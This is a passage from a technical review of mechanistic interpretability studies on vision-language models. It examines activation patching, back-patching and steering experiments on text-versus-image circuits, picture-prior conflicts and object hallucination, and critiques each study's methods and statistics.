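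Venhoff and colleagues then used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from gradients, to find which parts of the models mattered. In the text-only models, the early layers mattered at the subject's name and the later ones at the end of the prompt. When the subject was in a picture, the LLaVA models used only the later group, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both. Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the image tokens, so they compared a clear picture with a corrupted one. The experiment that found early layers mattered in LLaVA changed the question instead, so the two experiments traced different information, although their results seem to contradict each other.

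For a more direct test, they took the MLP outputs that the text-only model produced for a subject's name and copied them into the early layers of the matching LLaVA model. For each model, they used 100 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly and the text-only model correctly. The patch corrected 35 per cent of the answers, compared with 16 per cent when they chose the positions at random. The early layers of LLaVA evidently lack something useful that the name would have provided. But the 35 per cent figure somewhat overstates the effect, because they chose positions where the patch would favour the text-only model's answer.

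The explanation also predicts that a model should do better if it first writes down what the picture shows, since the name then passes through the early layers as text. With a prompt to reason step by step, Pixtral-12B's score on pictures rose from 36 to 48 per cent, while its text-only counterpart's score rose only from 41 to 45. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell from 19 to 18 per cent.

### Five tasks in two forms

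*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compares whole circuits on five tasks, each with a text version and a picture version. In the counting task, for example, the model must count the trees in a list such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree" or in a generated picture of the objects. The other tasks are arithmetic, naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. The table gives accuracy on the text version, then on the picture version.

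| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Colour by place | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.3 / 70.9 | 99.2 / 67.6 | 86.8 / 74.2 | 73.5 / 68.1 | 97.4 / 92.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 49.3 / 66.1 | 25.7 / 22.7 | 77.4 / 80.6 | 83.4 / 45.0 | 98.3 / 69.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.3 / 73.4 | 99.0 / 87.5 | 76.1 / 46.0 | 80.7 / 66.5 | 98.7 / 92.6 |

Text was easier in 13 of the 15 cases. Nikankin and colleagues found a gap for Gemma on factual recall, but Venhoff and colleagues, who excluded subjects that the model couldn't name, found none. Nikankin and colleagues describe no such filter, so their gap may include failures of recognition.

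A component in these circuits is one attention head or one MLP neuron at one position. There are too many to patch individually, so Nikankin and colleagues estimated each effect with attribution patching:

score = |(a′ − a) · g|.

Here a is the component's state on the prompt, and a′ is its state on a random prompt with a different answer. g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the component's state, averaged over five steps between the two prompts' embeddings. Because the score is an absolute value, components that work against the right answer can also be included in the circuit.

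They kept the highest-scoring components and replaced the states of all the others with those from the other prompt. The faithfulness of this set is the recovery score introduced earlier, where 0 means that every component has its state from the other prompt and 1 is the full model. The circuit for a task is the smallest set that scores above 0.8. On average, text circuits contained 7 per cent of all components and picture circuits 15 per cent.

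To compare the circuits, they divided each prompt into the data (the list or the picture), the question, and the last token, where the answer begins. The question is nearly the same in both versions, so its positions line up. No word in the list corresponds to a single patch of the picture, so for the data they ignored position and compared only which heads and neurons appeared. They measured overlap as the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components across both circuits, rescaled so that random circuits of the same sizes score zero.

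The overlap was close to zero in the data, 12 per cent in the question and 38 per cent at the last token, and 18 per cent overall. These scores understate how much the circuits share. Two circuits of equal size score 12 per cent when each shares about a fifth of its components with the other. Unequal sizes also limit the score. If one circuit contains 7 per cent of the components and the other 15, the overlap can't exceed 47 per cent, even when the larger contains all of the smaller.

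Circuits with low overlap may still compute the answer in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five text-only models. The circuits differed even when extraction was repeated under the same conditions, yet they carried out the same computation. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions kept at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers didn't compare circuits position by position, but their results suggest that testing what circuits do is more informative than measuring their overlap.

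Nikankin and colleagues ran such a test by swapping components between the picture circuit and the text circuit, then measuring faithfulness again. Swapping the components for the question or the last token had little effect, but swapping those for the data reduced faithfulness to the level of random components. The model therefore seems to process the list and the picture differently, then handle the question and produce the answer in much the same way.

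The pattern also appears in models that take in sound. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) found almost no overlap between the data components for text and audio in a Qwen model (about 0.01), and swapping them reduced performance to nearly random. The question and answer components were again interchangeable. But the overlap at the question was 0.54 to 0.68 across two models, far above the 12 per cent for pictures, so the low overlap for pictures is not a general feature of models that combine text with another kind of input.

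### Copying late image states into earlier layers

If the difference lies in how the model processes the data, it may be possible to correct it at the image tokens. At each layer, Nikankin and colleagues compared every image token with all the data tokens of the matching text prompt and took the highest cosine similarity. The average of these values rose with depth, but it became high only after the later positions had already received most of the image information they used.

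They therefore tried back-patching, which moves a state from a later layer to an earlier one.

1. Run the model on a picture and save the image-token states around a late layer, such as layer 36.
2. Run it again on the same picture and question, but overwrite the image tokens around an early layer, such as layer 5, with the saved states.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and see whether accuracy improves.

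Unlike restoring, this uses no corrupted input, so the gain isn't an indirect effect. The gain shows what the model can do with image states that it normally produces too late.

Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32 per cent of the gap with text. The table shows the gains on three of the tasks, with the original gap in brackets.

| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
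|---|---|---|---|
| Colour by place | 0.6 (12.6) | 4.0 (no gap) | 1.5 (30.1) |
| Factual recall | 0.3 (5.4) | 2.4 (38.4) | 1.8 (14.2) |
| Sentiment | 2.1 (4.8) | 17.8 (28.6) | 5.5 (6.1) |

The gains support the diagnosis because the patch changes only the image tokens. If the errors had arisen in processing the question or producing the answer, better image states at an early layer should have made little difference.

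Part of the improvement probably comes from selecting the best result. The researchers tried many combinations of layers for each model and task, reported the best, and describe no separate test set. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the stated search range gives 585 combinations, but seven of the 15 best pairs lie outside that range, so the actual search must have been different. The sentiment task has only 245 pictures. If a patch changed ten answers and each change was equally likely to help or hurt, the best of several hundred independent patches could easily gain 3 points by luck. Neighbouring layers give similar results, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

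The results on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, are less likely to be due to chance. Accuracy on 3,000 questions rose from 65.0 to 68.2 per cent for Qwen2-VL, from 62.2 to 66.2 for Pixtral and from 65.7 to 70.3 for Gemma.

A small text-only experiment shows how unstable the choice of layers can be. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) back-patched the last token of two-step questions and, as a control, injected a state from a prompt with a different answer. It tested 78 pairs of layers, then retested the two best. The table gives the advantage of those two pairs over the control in percentage points.

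| Layers | First run | Second run | Third run, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 13 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| 19 to 10 | 1.4 | 8.8 | −1.0 |

Extra computation could also explain the gains, because copying states from layer 36 to layer 5 sends the image tokens through the layers in between a second time. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by back-patching the text prompts, whose data tokens are already text, and found smaller gains than for images in about 79 per cent of cases. But text accuracy was above 97 per cent in five of the 15 cases, so it had little room to rise. They also repeated the back-patch up to ten times, and accuracy generally fell after the first. More processing therefore isn't always better, though the repeated patches may have produced states too unlike those the model was trained on.

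It is also uncertain whether the late states help because they resemble text. The similarity measure compares an image token with text at the same layer, while back-patching puts a state from layer 36 beside text from layer 5. *LatentLens* (2026) found that image tokens entering the language model already resemble text states from about layers 8 to 16. A same-layer comparison would miss this resemblance. The late states may help because they contain a more complete description of the picture, whether or not they are more like text.

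In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue that image states hardly change between layers, which would leave back-patching little to add. In PaliGemma-3B, copying image states from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17 barely altered the output, while doing the same to the text states changed it drastically. However, layers 15 to 17 are the last three of 18, where little opportunity remains for information to pass from the image to the text. The text patch also overwrites the last position, which determines the answer. When Shanbhag and colleagues copied the early image states into middle layers instead, the output changed more.

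Factual recall gained little from back-patching, even though it is the task that late recognition explains most clearly. When Venhoff and colleagues tried back-patching on the LLaVA models, it corrected 13 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 35 per cent for MLP outputs from the text-only model. Patches from random positions corrected 16 per cent, but these also contained the subject's name in processed form, so they are not an information-free baseline. With only 300 questions, the difference between 13 and 16 per cent could easily be chance. LLaVA had got every question wrong beforehand, so the test measured only corrections, not any right answers that back-patching might have spoiled.

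## When the picture contradicts prior knowledge

In the last section's tasks, the picture and the text held the same information, but a picture can also contradict what a model learned in training. A model shown a blue banana and asked for its colour may answer "yellow". Unlike errors about which objects are present, this one concerns an object in the picture. Four studies from 2026 used activation patching to find where a model resolves such conflicts, and two of them seem to disagree about whether the last token of the prompt matters.

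The newest models rarely answer from prior knowledge when the picture contradicts it. Vankadaru and DuTell used pictures such as a pirate with an eagle, and kept only the cases where a model gave the expected answer ("parrot") without the picture. When shown the picture, eleven open models followed it 64 to 82 per cent of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon followed it 90 to 95 per cent of the time, counting only replies that gave one of the two answers.

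### The Visual-Counterfact dataset

Much of this work relies on Visual-Counterfact, a dataset that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025). For each of 575 objects with a typical colour, they found a photograph on a white background and changed only the object's hue, so that a strawberry turns blue but keeps its texture and shading. They chose the new colour from the five common colours to which LLaVA-NeXT gave the lowest probability for that object. They also made 877 pairs of pictures showing the relative size of two objects. In the altered version, the object that is at least ten times smaller in reality, such as a fly beside a strawberry, appears about three times as wide as the other.

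When a picture contradicts prior knowledge, the right answer depends on whether the question is about the picture ("What color is this strawberry?") or about prior knowledge ("What color are most strawberries?"). With recoloured pictures, three models answered 82 to 84 per cent of the picture questions correctly but only 38 to 47 per cent of the prior-knowledge questions. With ordinary pictures, they answered 84 to 87 per cent of the prior-knowledge questions correctly. On this dataset, the models more often wrongly answer from the picture than wrongly answer from prior knowledge.

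### Replacing one state or all of them

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested ten models with questions such as "What color is the banana?" They applied the logit lens at the last token to find the crossover, the first layer at which the answer based on the picture reliably outscores the answer based on prior knowledge. The crossover's average position ranged across models from 36 to 71 per cent of the way through the network.

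They then patched nine of the models at a layer chosen from this analysis, using 100 colour examples for each model. They replaced states in a run on the blue banana with those from a run on the yellow one, and counted a flip when the answer changed from "blue", the visual answer, to "yellow", the answer from prior knowledge. Replacing the last token's state flipped 0 to 1 per cent of answers. The table gives the percentages for larger groups of tokens.

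| Model | All tokens | Image tokens | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus-Pro | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| InternVL2-26B | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that patching the last token, a standard method for text models, fails in vision-language models because visual information is spread over many tokens.

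The figures for all tokens are almost no evidence of where the computation happens. If a researcher replaces every token's state after layer 12, the model performs the same computation from layer 13 onwards as it did for the yellow banana, so it must produce the same next token. The same would be true at layer 5 or layer 25. The 60 to 84 per cent therefore measures how often a model outputs "blue" for the blue banana and "yellow" for the yellow one, which two ordinary runs would show without patching.

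In most of the models, the colour was still in the image tokens at the patched layer. Qwen2-VL-7B was an exception. Replacing its text tokens alone flipped no answers, but replacing both text and image tokens flipped 25 more than replacing the image tokens alone. This interaction, of the kind defined earlier, suggests that the text tokens already held some information about the colour. The form of the question can matter too. For object recognition, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* reports that patching text tokens never produced the other picture's answer when the question was open, but often did in the middle layers when the question listed the possible answers.

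### Why the last token seemed not to matter

The result for the last token is a false negative, at least as a general claim about vision-language models. Vankadaru and DuTell point out that the effect has to move from the image tokens to the last token at some depth, because the architecture fixes what happens at the two ends of the network.

| States replaced | After the first layer | After the last layer |
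|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | nearly the full effect | no effect |
| Last token | little effect | the full effect |
| All tokens | the full effect | the full effect |

After an early layer, the last token's state still lacks most of the information it needs from the picture. If a researcher replaces that state, later layers can still get information about the blue banana from the image tokens. After the last layer, only the last token's state can affect the next word.

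Vankadaru and DuTell copied states from a run on a greyscale version of the picture into a run on the original, one eighth of the layers at a time, to find where the effect moves from the image tokens to the last token. The effects at the two positions became equal between 53 and 74 per cent of the way through the network, and at 58 per cent in LLaVA-1.5-7B, or about layer 19 of 32. In one example, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched this model at layer 12, where the last token should have little effect. The exact point where the effects become equal depends on the second picture, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

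Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trace the practice of patching the last token to Meng and colleagues' work on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. But Meng and colleagues tested every token at every layer, and found large effects at the end of the prompt only in the last layers. Patching only the last token a third of the way through a text model's layers could therefore produce the same false negative.

The direction of the flips also limits what they show. "Yellow" is both the usual colour of a banana and the colour in the picture that supplied the new states, so the model could have reached it by reading that picture, without using prior knowledge. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found no flips towards the visual answer in 900 examples and infer that the effect works in only one direction. However, the copied states came from a run on a yellow banana, and nothing in that run supports the answer "blue".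 To test the other direction, they would have had to copy states from the run on the blue banana into the run on the yellow one.

The experiment seems to trace how a model reads colour in general, not how it settles a conflict. Vankadaru and DuTell found much the same depth in nine models when the picture agreed with the prior. They also could not detect a difference in depth between conflicts where the model's answer followed the picture and those where it followed the prior.

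The claim that models encode the colour but fail to use it rests mainly on other evidence. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the model's states differed between the two pictures by about the same amount whether it went on to answer correctly or wrongly. Probes could also identify the colour after the first tenth of the layers. Across seven models, the final difference between the two answers' logits predicted the success rate, with a correlation of 0.85, while the difference between the states did not. But a strong correlation is to be expected, because they counted a success whenever that logit difference was positive.

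In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to redraw pictures from the final image-token states of three models. The pictures showed animals with the wrong number of legs, which the models almost never counted correctly. People found the altered leg count in 93 to 98 per cent of the redrawn pictures, so the information was still in the model. The redrawn pictures don't show whether it reached the last token.

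### Changing the question instead of the picture

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) also used the recoloured pictures in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, but they kept the picture fixed and changed the question. They asked what colour the object is either "here" or "usually". The two kinds of picture and the two questions give four cases, shown with their correct answers.

| | "here" | "usually" |
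|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | yellow | yellow |
| Blue banana | blue | yellow |

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared the two pictures in the first column, using a similar question. Lietzow and colleagues compared the two questions in the bottom row. Both comparisons are between "blue" and "yellow", but they estimate different effects. Changing the picture finds states that carry the colour shown in it, while changing the question finds states that determine whether the model's answer follows the picture or prior knowledge.

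Neither comparison starts from the original mistake, where the model answers "yellow" to a question about the blue banana in the picture. In the first study, a model that already gave that answer could not be counted as flipping to it. Lietzow and colleagues kept only pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 of 467, depending on the model.

They patched only the last token in Qwen2.5-VL (3B and 7B), LLaVA-NeXT-7B and PaliGemma 2 (3B and 10B), and this changed many answers. In LLaVA-NeXT, copying the state from the "here" run into the "usually" run changed half of the answers by layer 12 of 32. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had found an average crossover at 12.7 for LLaVA-NeXT, but almost no effect at the last token. The likely reason is that information about the question reaches the last token before the colour does.

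Copying in the other direction, from "usually" to "here", took 3 more layers to change half of the answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 19 more in LLaVA-NeXT. Lietzow and colleagues infer that models answer from the picture by default and need extra computation to answer from prior knowledge.

### The heads depend on the contrast

To find the components responsible, Lietzow and colleagues patched each attention head in both directions. In each model, they selected 8 to 24 heads whose patched states moved the answer strongly towards the source run's answer. Together with selected heads that had the opposite effect, these made up 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of all heads. Most were in the second half of the network. Some late heads directly raised the logit of an answer, while earlier ones seemed to control which information reached the last token. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the selected heads attended less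 to the picture when the question said "usually". In PaliGemma their attention hardly changed, so the difference must come from the information at the positions they attended to.

Setting the 8 to 24 attention heads to zero at the last token flipped 68 to 96 per cent of the answers based on prior knowledge, but at most 7.5 per cent of those based on the picture. Removing a single head flipped 59 per cent of the prior-knowledge answers in PaliGemma-3B, but no more than 9 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whichever head was removed.

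Part of this asymmetry may come from the choice of examples. LLaVA-NeXT answered only 22 per cent of the "usually" questions correctly on recoloured pictures, and its correct answers may have had only a small lead in logits, which would make them easy to flip. Comparing changes in logit difference would be fairer than comparing flip rates. But removing just any heads is unlikely to flip as many answers, since removing the smaller groups of heads with the opposite effect flipped at most 19 per cent of prior answers.

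As a check, Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search with the question fixed and the picture changed. The table shows the percentage of prior and visual answers that flipped when they removed the heads found in each search.

| Model | Question changed: prior / visual | Picture changed: prior / visual |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9 / 1.4 | 1.4 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4 / 2.4 | 0.5 / 9.0 |
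| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0 / 7.5 | 3.8 / 32.1 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 95.9 / 0.8 | 35.7 / 17.4 |
| PaliGemma-10B | 88.7 / 1.7 | 25.7 / 1.8 |

They take both searches to support the same conclusion, because even the highest rate for visual answers in the second search (40.6) is below the lowest rate for prior answers in the first (68.4). But this comparison hides a reversal in the Qwen and LLaVA models, where the heads from the second search matter more for visual answers than for prior ones. Visual answers may still be harder to disrupt overall, but the evidence that they depend on no particular heads comes from a search designed to find heads that respond to the question.

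The second search also settles the apparent disagreement about the last token. With the picture as the contrast, patching the last token still worked, and most of the effect came from a span 7 to 16 layers long that started 52 to 76 per cent of the way through the network. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues would probably have seen flips at the last token too if they had patched later layers.

The heads from the first search are not specific to colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated that search on 17 to 33 pictures per model from a set made for *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), including one of a snowplow clearing sand, and found most of the same heads. Removing the heads selected on this set flipped 38 to 59 per cent of prior answers and 4 to 14 per cent of visual ones, although the difference in LLaVA-NeXT could be due to chance.

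A head that settles conflicts between the picture and the prior should matter most when they disagree. As the next step, Lietzow and colleagues propose patching each head in all four cases to check whether its effect with the blue banana and the "usually" question exceeds what the picture and the question contribute separately.

### Does steering confirm the location?

Steering changes a model's internal states during a run to push its answers in a chosen direction. If patching has found the states that determine whether a model answers from the picture or from prior knowledge, steering those states should work better than steering others.

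Li and colleagues tested how models handle such contradictions with WhatIfVis, a set of 3,049 examples about colour, count, size, weight, and place or time. They gave the model each example twice, telling it once to consider only the image and once to ignore it, and counted the example as correct only if the model preferred the right answer under both instructions. Six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families averaged 14.7 per cent, while random choices would score 25 per cent. Accuracy under the two instructions taken separately was 45.7 and 68.9 per cent, which implies that the models preferred the same answer under both in about 85 per cent of examples.

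Training on 1,136 of the examples raised the average to 52.7 per cent. Li and colleagues then patched the trained models, because the original ones followed both instructions too rarely. They again varied the instruction and kept the picture fixed. Replacing attention outputs at the last token changed the answer only in a band of at most 12 layers in the middle to upper part of each network. The depth of this band differed between architectures. Since the training may have created or moved this mechanism, the original models may not use the same layers.

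For steering, Li and colleagues learned a direction u of length one and replaced the last token's state h with

h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu,

where one value of c favours the picture and another the prior. Applied to the original models without any instruction, this raised the average from 14.7 to 37.7 per cent. A random direction at the same layers gave 5.9 per cent.

The table sets this beside the other attempts. The results use different measures, so their sizes are not comparable.

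| Study | What the researchers changed | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | added the average difference between "this" and "most" runs | last token, several layers | moved 90 to 94% of colour answers from prior to picture, and 46 to 57% the other way |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | added a direction or features that separate recoloured from original pictures | all tokens, one layer | raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 points |
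| Li and colleagues | set a learned direction | last token, layers found by patching | raised paired accuracy by 23 points |
| Vankadaru and DuTell | tripled how far 20 heads depart from their average output | last token | corrected 12 to 33% of answers that had followed the prior |

The gains that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report don't support the location they found by patching. In InternVL2-8B, whose average crossover was at layer 21, adding the average difference raised accuracy by 3.4 points at layer 3, but by only 0.3 at layer 26 and not at all at layer 19. They conclude that the crossover shows where the decision becomes visible rather than where to change it. The best gains were only 4 to 11 answers out of 293, chosen from a search over five layers and many strengths, so some of the improvement may be luck.

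They also found that steering only the last token had no effect, whereas Golovanevsky and colleagues changed most colour answers that way. The choice of contrast may also explain this discrepancy. The colours being contrasted vary by object, such as blue and yellow for a banana but orange and grey for an elephant, so averaging over many objects removes most of the information about any one colour. The contrast between "this" and "most" is the same for every object, so averaging preserves it.

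Golovanevsky and colleagues compared layers and found that steering colour answers towards the picture worked best in layers 16 to 21 of networks with 28 to 32 layers. This supports the idea that the last token's state in the middle to late layers controls whether the model answers from the picture or from prior knowledge. Steering towards the picture was also easier than steering towards prior knowledge, which fits the asymmetry Lietzow and colleagues found by removing heads.

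Li and colleagues used a random direction at the same layers as a control, which shows that the learned direction matters but doesn't test whether the choice of layers does. To test that, they would have to learn a direction at other layers and see whether it works less well. In experiments on editing facts in GPT-J, edits succeeded at nearly every layer, so the choice of layers may not matter here either.

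Vankadaru and DuTell used a stricter test, comparing their 20 chosen heads with random heads from the same layers. Amplifying the chosen heads corrected more answers than amplifying the random ones in eight of nine models. On a second set of conflicts, it did so in only five of the nine, and it also made some answers wrong that had correctly followed the picture.

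## Wrong answers about which objects are present

Vision-language models also sometimes report objects that aren't in the picture, an error researchers call object hallucination. Three studies applied activation patching to questions like "Is there a dog in the picture?" and came to different conclusions about which parts of the model matter.

### The POPE questions

Early tests counted false objects in a model's captions, but the count depended on the prompt. When researchers asked the original LLaVA for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", the share of false objects rose from 10.5 to 18.8 per cent. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) replaced captions with yes-or-no questions. Its benchmark, POPE, has six questions for each of 500 COCO photographs. Half of the questions name an object in the photograph and half name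 an absent one. POPE picks the absent objects in one of three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. The last method gives the hardest set of questions, called adversarial. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.7 per cent on the random set to 74.4 per cent on the adversarial one.

The original LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95 per cent of the questions in every set, so it rarely missed an object but had an accuracy of only 51 to 54 per cent. A model can give fewer false "yes" answers by answering "no" more often, so a fair test must also count the objects it misses.

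Some answers that POPE marks as wrong are right, because COCO's annotations contain mistakes. *RePOPE* (2025), a relabelled version, corrects many more "yes" labels than "no" labels. In *SpecLook* (2026), a system accepted some answers after a single look at the picture, and POPE marked 234 of these as wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 were right and another 41 were about ambiguous pictures. The share of right answers is probably lower among all answers that POPE marks as wrong, since the system kept looking when it seemed unsure. But *DASH* (2025) also reports many wrong labels among the few false "yes" answers that newer models still give.

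### One trace for "yes" and one for "no"

Li, Ye and colleagues (*Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, 2025) and Liu and colleagues both measured a pure indirect effect by corrupting the picture with noise and restoring clean states, but most of their other choices differed.

| | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | on the whole picture | on all image tokens |
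| Questions | objects present in 500 pictures | 1,000 questions about absent objects |
| Models | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat | five models from four families |
| Restored | one block or state in one layer, for one group of tokens | one attention or MLP block in one layer |
| Outcome | probability of "yes" | logit difference between right and wrong answers |
| Quantity of interest | average share of the lost probability recovered | difference in effect between right answers and hallucinations |

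Li and colleagues sorted the tokens into seven groups. Three were image tokens, those before, on and after the object. The other four were the early words of the prompt, the object's name, the later words and the last token. Attention at the last token had a strong effect in the middle layers. Around layer 15 of 32, the last token began to attend much more to the object's image tokens and to its name. MLPs mattered first at the object's image tokens, then at its name and finally at the last token.

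Every object in this trace was present, so the right answer was always "yes" and the trace includes no hallucinations. A component that raises the probability of "yes" for any clear picture would look the same as one that carries information about the dog. Li and colleagues could separate the two by tracing questions about absent objects, where a component that carries information about the picture should favour "no".

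Liu and colleagues had the opposite limitation because the right answer to all their questions was "no". They assigned a block to the "grounding pathway" if restoring it favoured the right answer more when the model had answered correctly than when it had hallucinated, and to the "hallucination pathway" if the reverse was true. The two pathways together contained 36 to 75 per cent of all blocks, depending on the model, so they are hardly localised.

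The strongest grounding components were mostly MLPs, whereas Li and colleagues emphasise attention. Both results can be right, because a block that contributes equally to right and wrong answers could have a large average effect, but Liu and colleagues would leave it out of both pathways.

They then measured the average effect of restoring one component. In the table, positive values favour the right answer.

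| Model | Grounding: right answers / hallucinations | "Hallucination": right answers / hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.59 / −1.08 | −0.53 / 0.01 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.51 / −0.31 | −0.01 / 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 0.13 / −0.07 | −0.05 / 0.06 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.83 / −0.31 | −0.09 / −0.16 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.67 / −0.28 | −0.46 / 0.09 |

Restoring clean states would produce the sign change in the grounding pathway even if its components did the same thing when the model answers correctly and when it hallucinates. Suppose the logit difference is 0 in the corrupted run, +3 in a clean run with the right answer, and −2 in a clean run with a hallucination. If restoring a component always moves the logit difference a third of the way from its corrupted value to its clean value, the component's effect is +1 in the first case and −0.67 in the second. The sign change alone therefore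 doesn't establish Liu and colleagues' inference that the components carry a language-based bias when the model hallucinates.

The name "hallucination pathway" also fits poorly. In four of the five models, restoring one of the pathway's components during a hallucination moved the answer, on average, slightly towards the right one. These components seem to oppose whatever answer the model gives, much as the negative name movers do in GPT-2.

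Liu and colleagues also describe both pathways as redundant, because restoring a whole pathway produced an effect that was on average only 32 per cent of the sum of its components' absolute effects. But the figure could also be low without redundancy if some components' effects have opposite signs. For example, if three components have effects of 2, 1 and −1 that simply add up, their joint effect is 2, which is half the sum of their absolute effects.

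### Fewer hallucinations or just fewer "yes" answers?

Both groups then tried to reduce errors by manipulating the outputs of the components they had found. Li and colleagues took the last token's attention and MLP outputs from the three layers with the highest recovery and added them to the outputs of later layers. Liu and colleagues multiplied the outputs of "hallucination" components by 0.25 or 0.5. They report 40 to 76 per cent fewer hallucinations, with accuracy at most 2 points lower.

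That accuracy figure hides an increase in missed objects. When half of the questions have the answer "yes",

missed objects = 2 × (100 − accuracy) − false "yes",

where missed objects are a percentage of the questions about present objects and false "yes" answers a percentage of those about absent ones. For Llama, this gives 2 × (100 − 84.8) − 18.4 = 12.0 per cent before the change and 26.4 per cent after it. Li and colleagues report no false "yes" rates, but their accuracy A and F1 score F, both as fractions, determine the share of present objects that the model found: F(1 − A)/(1 − F). The table gives the results for the adversarial questions in per cent, before and after each change.

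| Study | Model | False "yes" | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.8 → 8.6 | 27.2 → 21.1 |
| | Qwen-VL-Chat | 10.6 → 13.2 | 27.3 → 17.2 |
| | LLaVA-NeXT | 26.3 → 18.6 | 11.3 → 10.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4 → 4.0 | 15.2 → 21.6 |
| | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0 → 3.0 | 18.0 → 20.0 |
| | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4 → 4.4 | 12.0 → 26.4 |
| | InternVL3-8B | 15.6 → 5.6 | 7.6 → 21.6 |
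| | InternVL3-14B | 15.5 → 9.0 | 8.5 → 15.5 |

In all five models that Liu and colleagues tested, missed objects rose by at least as much as false "yes" answers fell. The models said "no" more often but did not get better at telling present objects from absent ones. Requiring a higher logit for "yes" could have a similar effect without any knowledge of the circuit. The choice of components matters, because scaling down random ones slightly increased false "yes" answers in the three models where this was tested. But these results are evidence that the chosen components influence the balance between "yes" and "no", not that they cause hallucinations.

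The reductions on a second benchmark, AMBER, don't settle this either, because every AMBER question Liu and colleagues used has the answer "no". Their figures for Qwen3-VL, Llama and InternVL3-8B also probably include the 100 questions used to choose the settings. They say these figures come from 400 held-out questions, but 88.2 per cent of 400 is not a whole number, and the percentages do fit 500 questions.

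The method of Li and colleagues reduced both hallucinated and missed objects in two models, which a shift towards answering "no" can't explain. In Qwen-VL-Chat, however, it increased hallucinations, and accuracy rose only because the model found more of the objects that were present. Accuracy also rose much less in the newer Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, by 0.6 and 1.0 points.

Their further tests support targeting the middle layers but give little evidence that the exact tracing results matter. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the full method raised accuracy from 79.0 to 85.2 per cent. Accuracy was 78.5 per cent when the method was confined to the first ten layers and 80.4 per cent when it was confined to the last ten. But weighting the chosen layers equally, instead of by their recovery, still gave 84.4 per cent.

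### Reading "yes" in the middle layers

Zhang used the logit lens on POPE errors and usually found the right answer in the middle layers, but patching almost never corrected the model's answer.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the lens may favour "yes" whatever the picture shows. Zhang reports that it ranked the right answer first in 95 to 100 per cent of the errors where the model had said "no", but in under 5 per cent of those where the model had said "yes". A lens that always gave "yes" would produce the same pattern, because it would be right only when the true answer was "yes". That was the case in 74 per cent of LLaVA's errors, and the lens found the right answer in 74.5 per cent.

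One of Zhang's interventions fits this explanation. Adding the lens's logits from layer 12 to LLaVA's final logits corrected 122 of the model's 142 wrong "no" answers but none of its 51 wrong "yes" answers. A general push towards "yes" would have the same effect. The published counts for the other two models are too inconsistent to check. For example, Zhang classes 18 of Qwen2.5-VL's 42 wrong "yes" answers as readable, which is 43 per cent, not under 5 per cent.

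Incorrect labels affect this result too. Most of LLaVA's errors were "no" answers to questions labelled "yes", the group in which *RePOPE* found the most incorrect labels. Some of these answers may have been correct because the object was absent.

### What the donor state carries

Zhang's patches copied a state from a donor run into a receiver run with the opposite right answer. If both runs had the same right answer, the patch could simply transfer the donor's answer, and a flip would show nothing about information already in the receiver.

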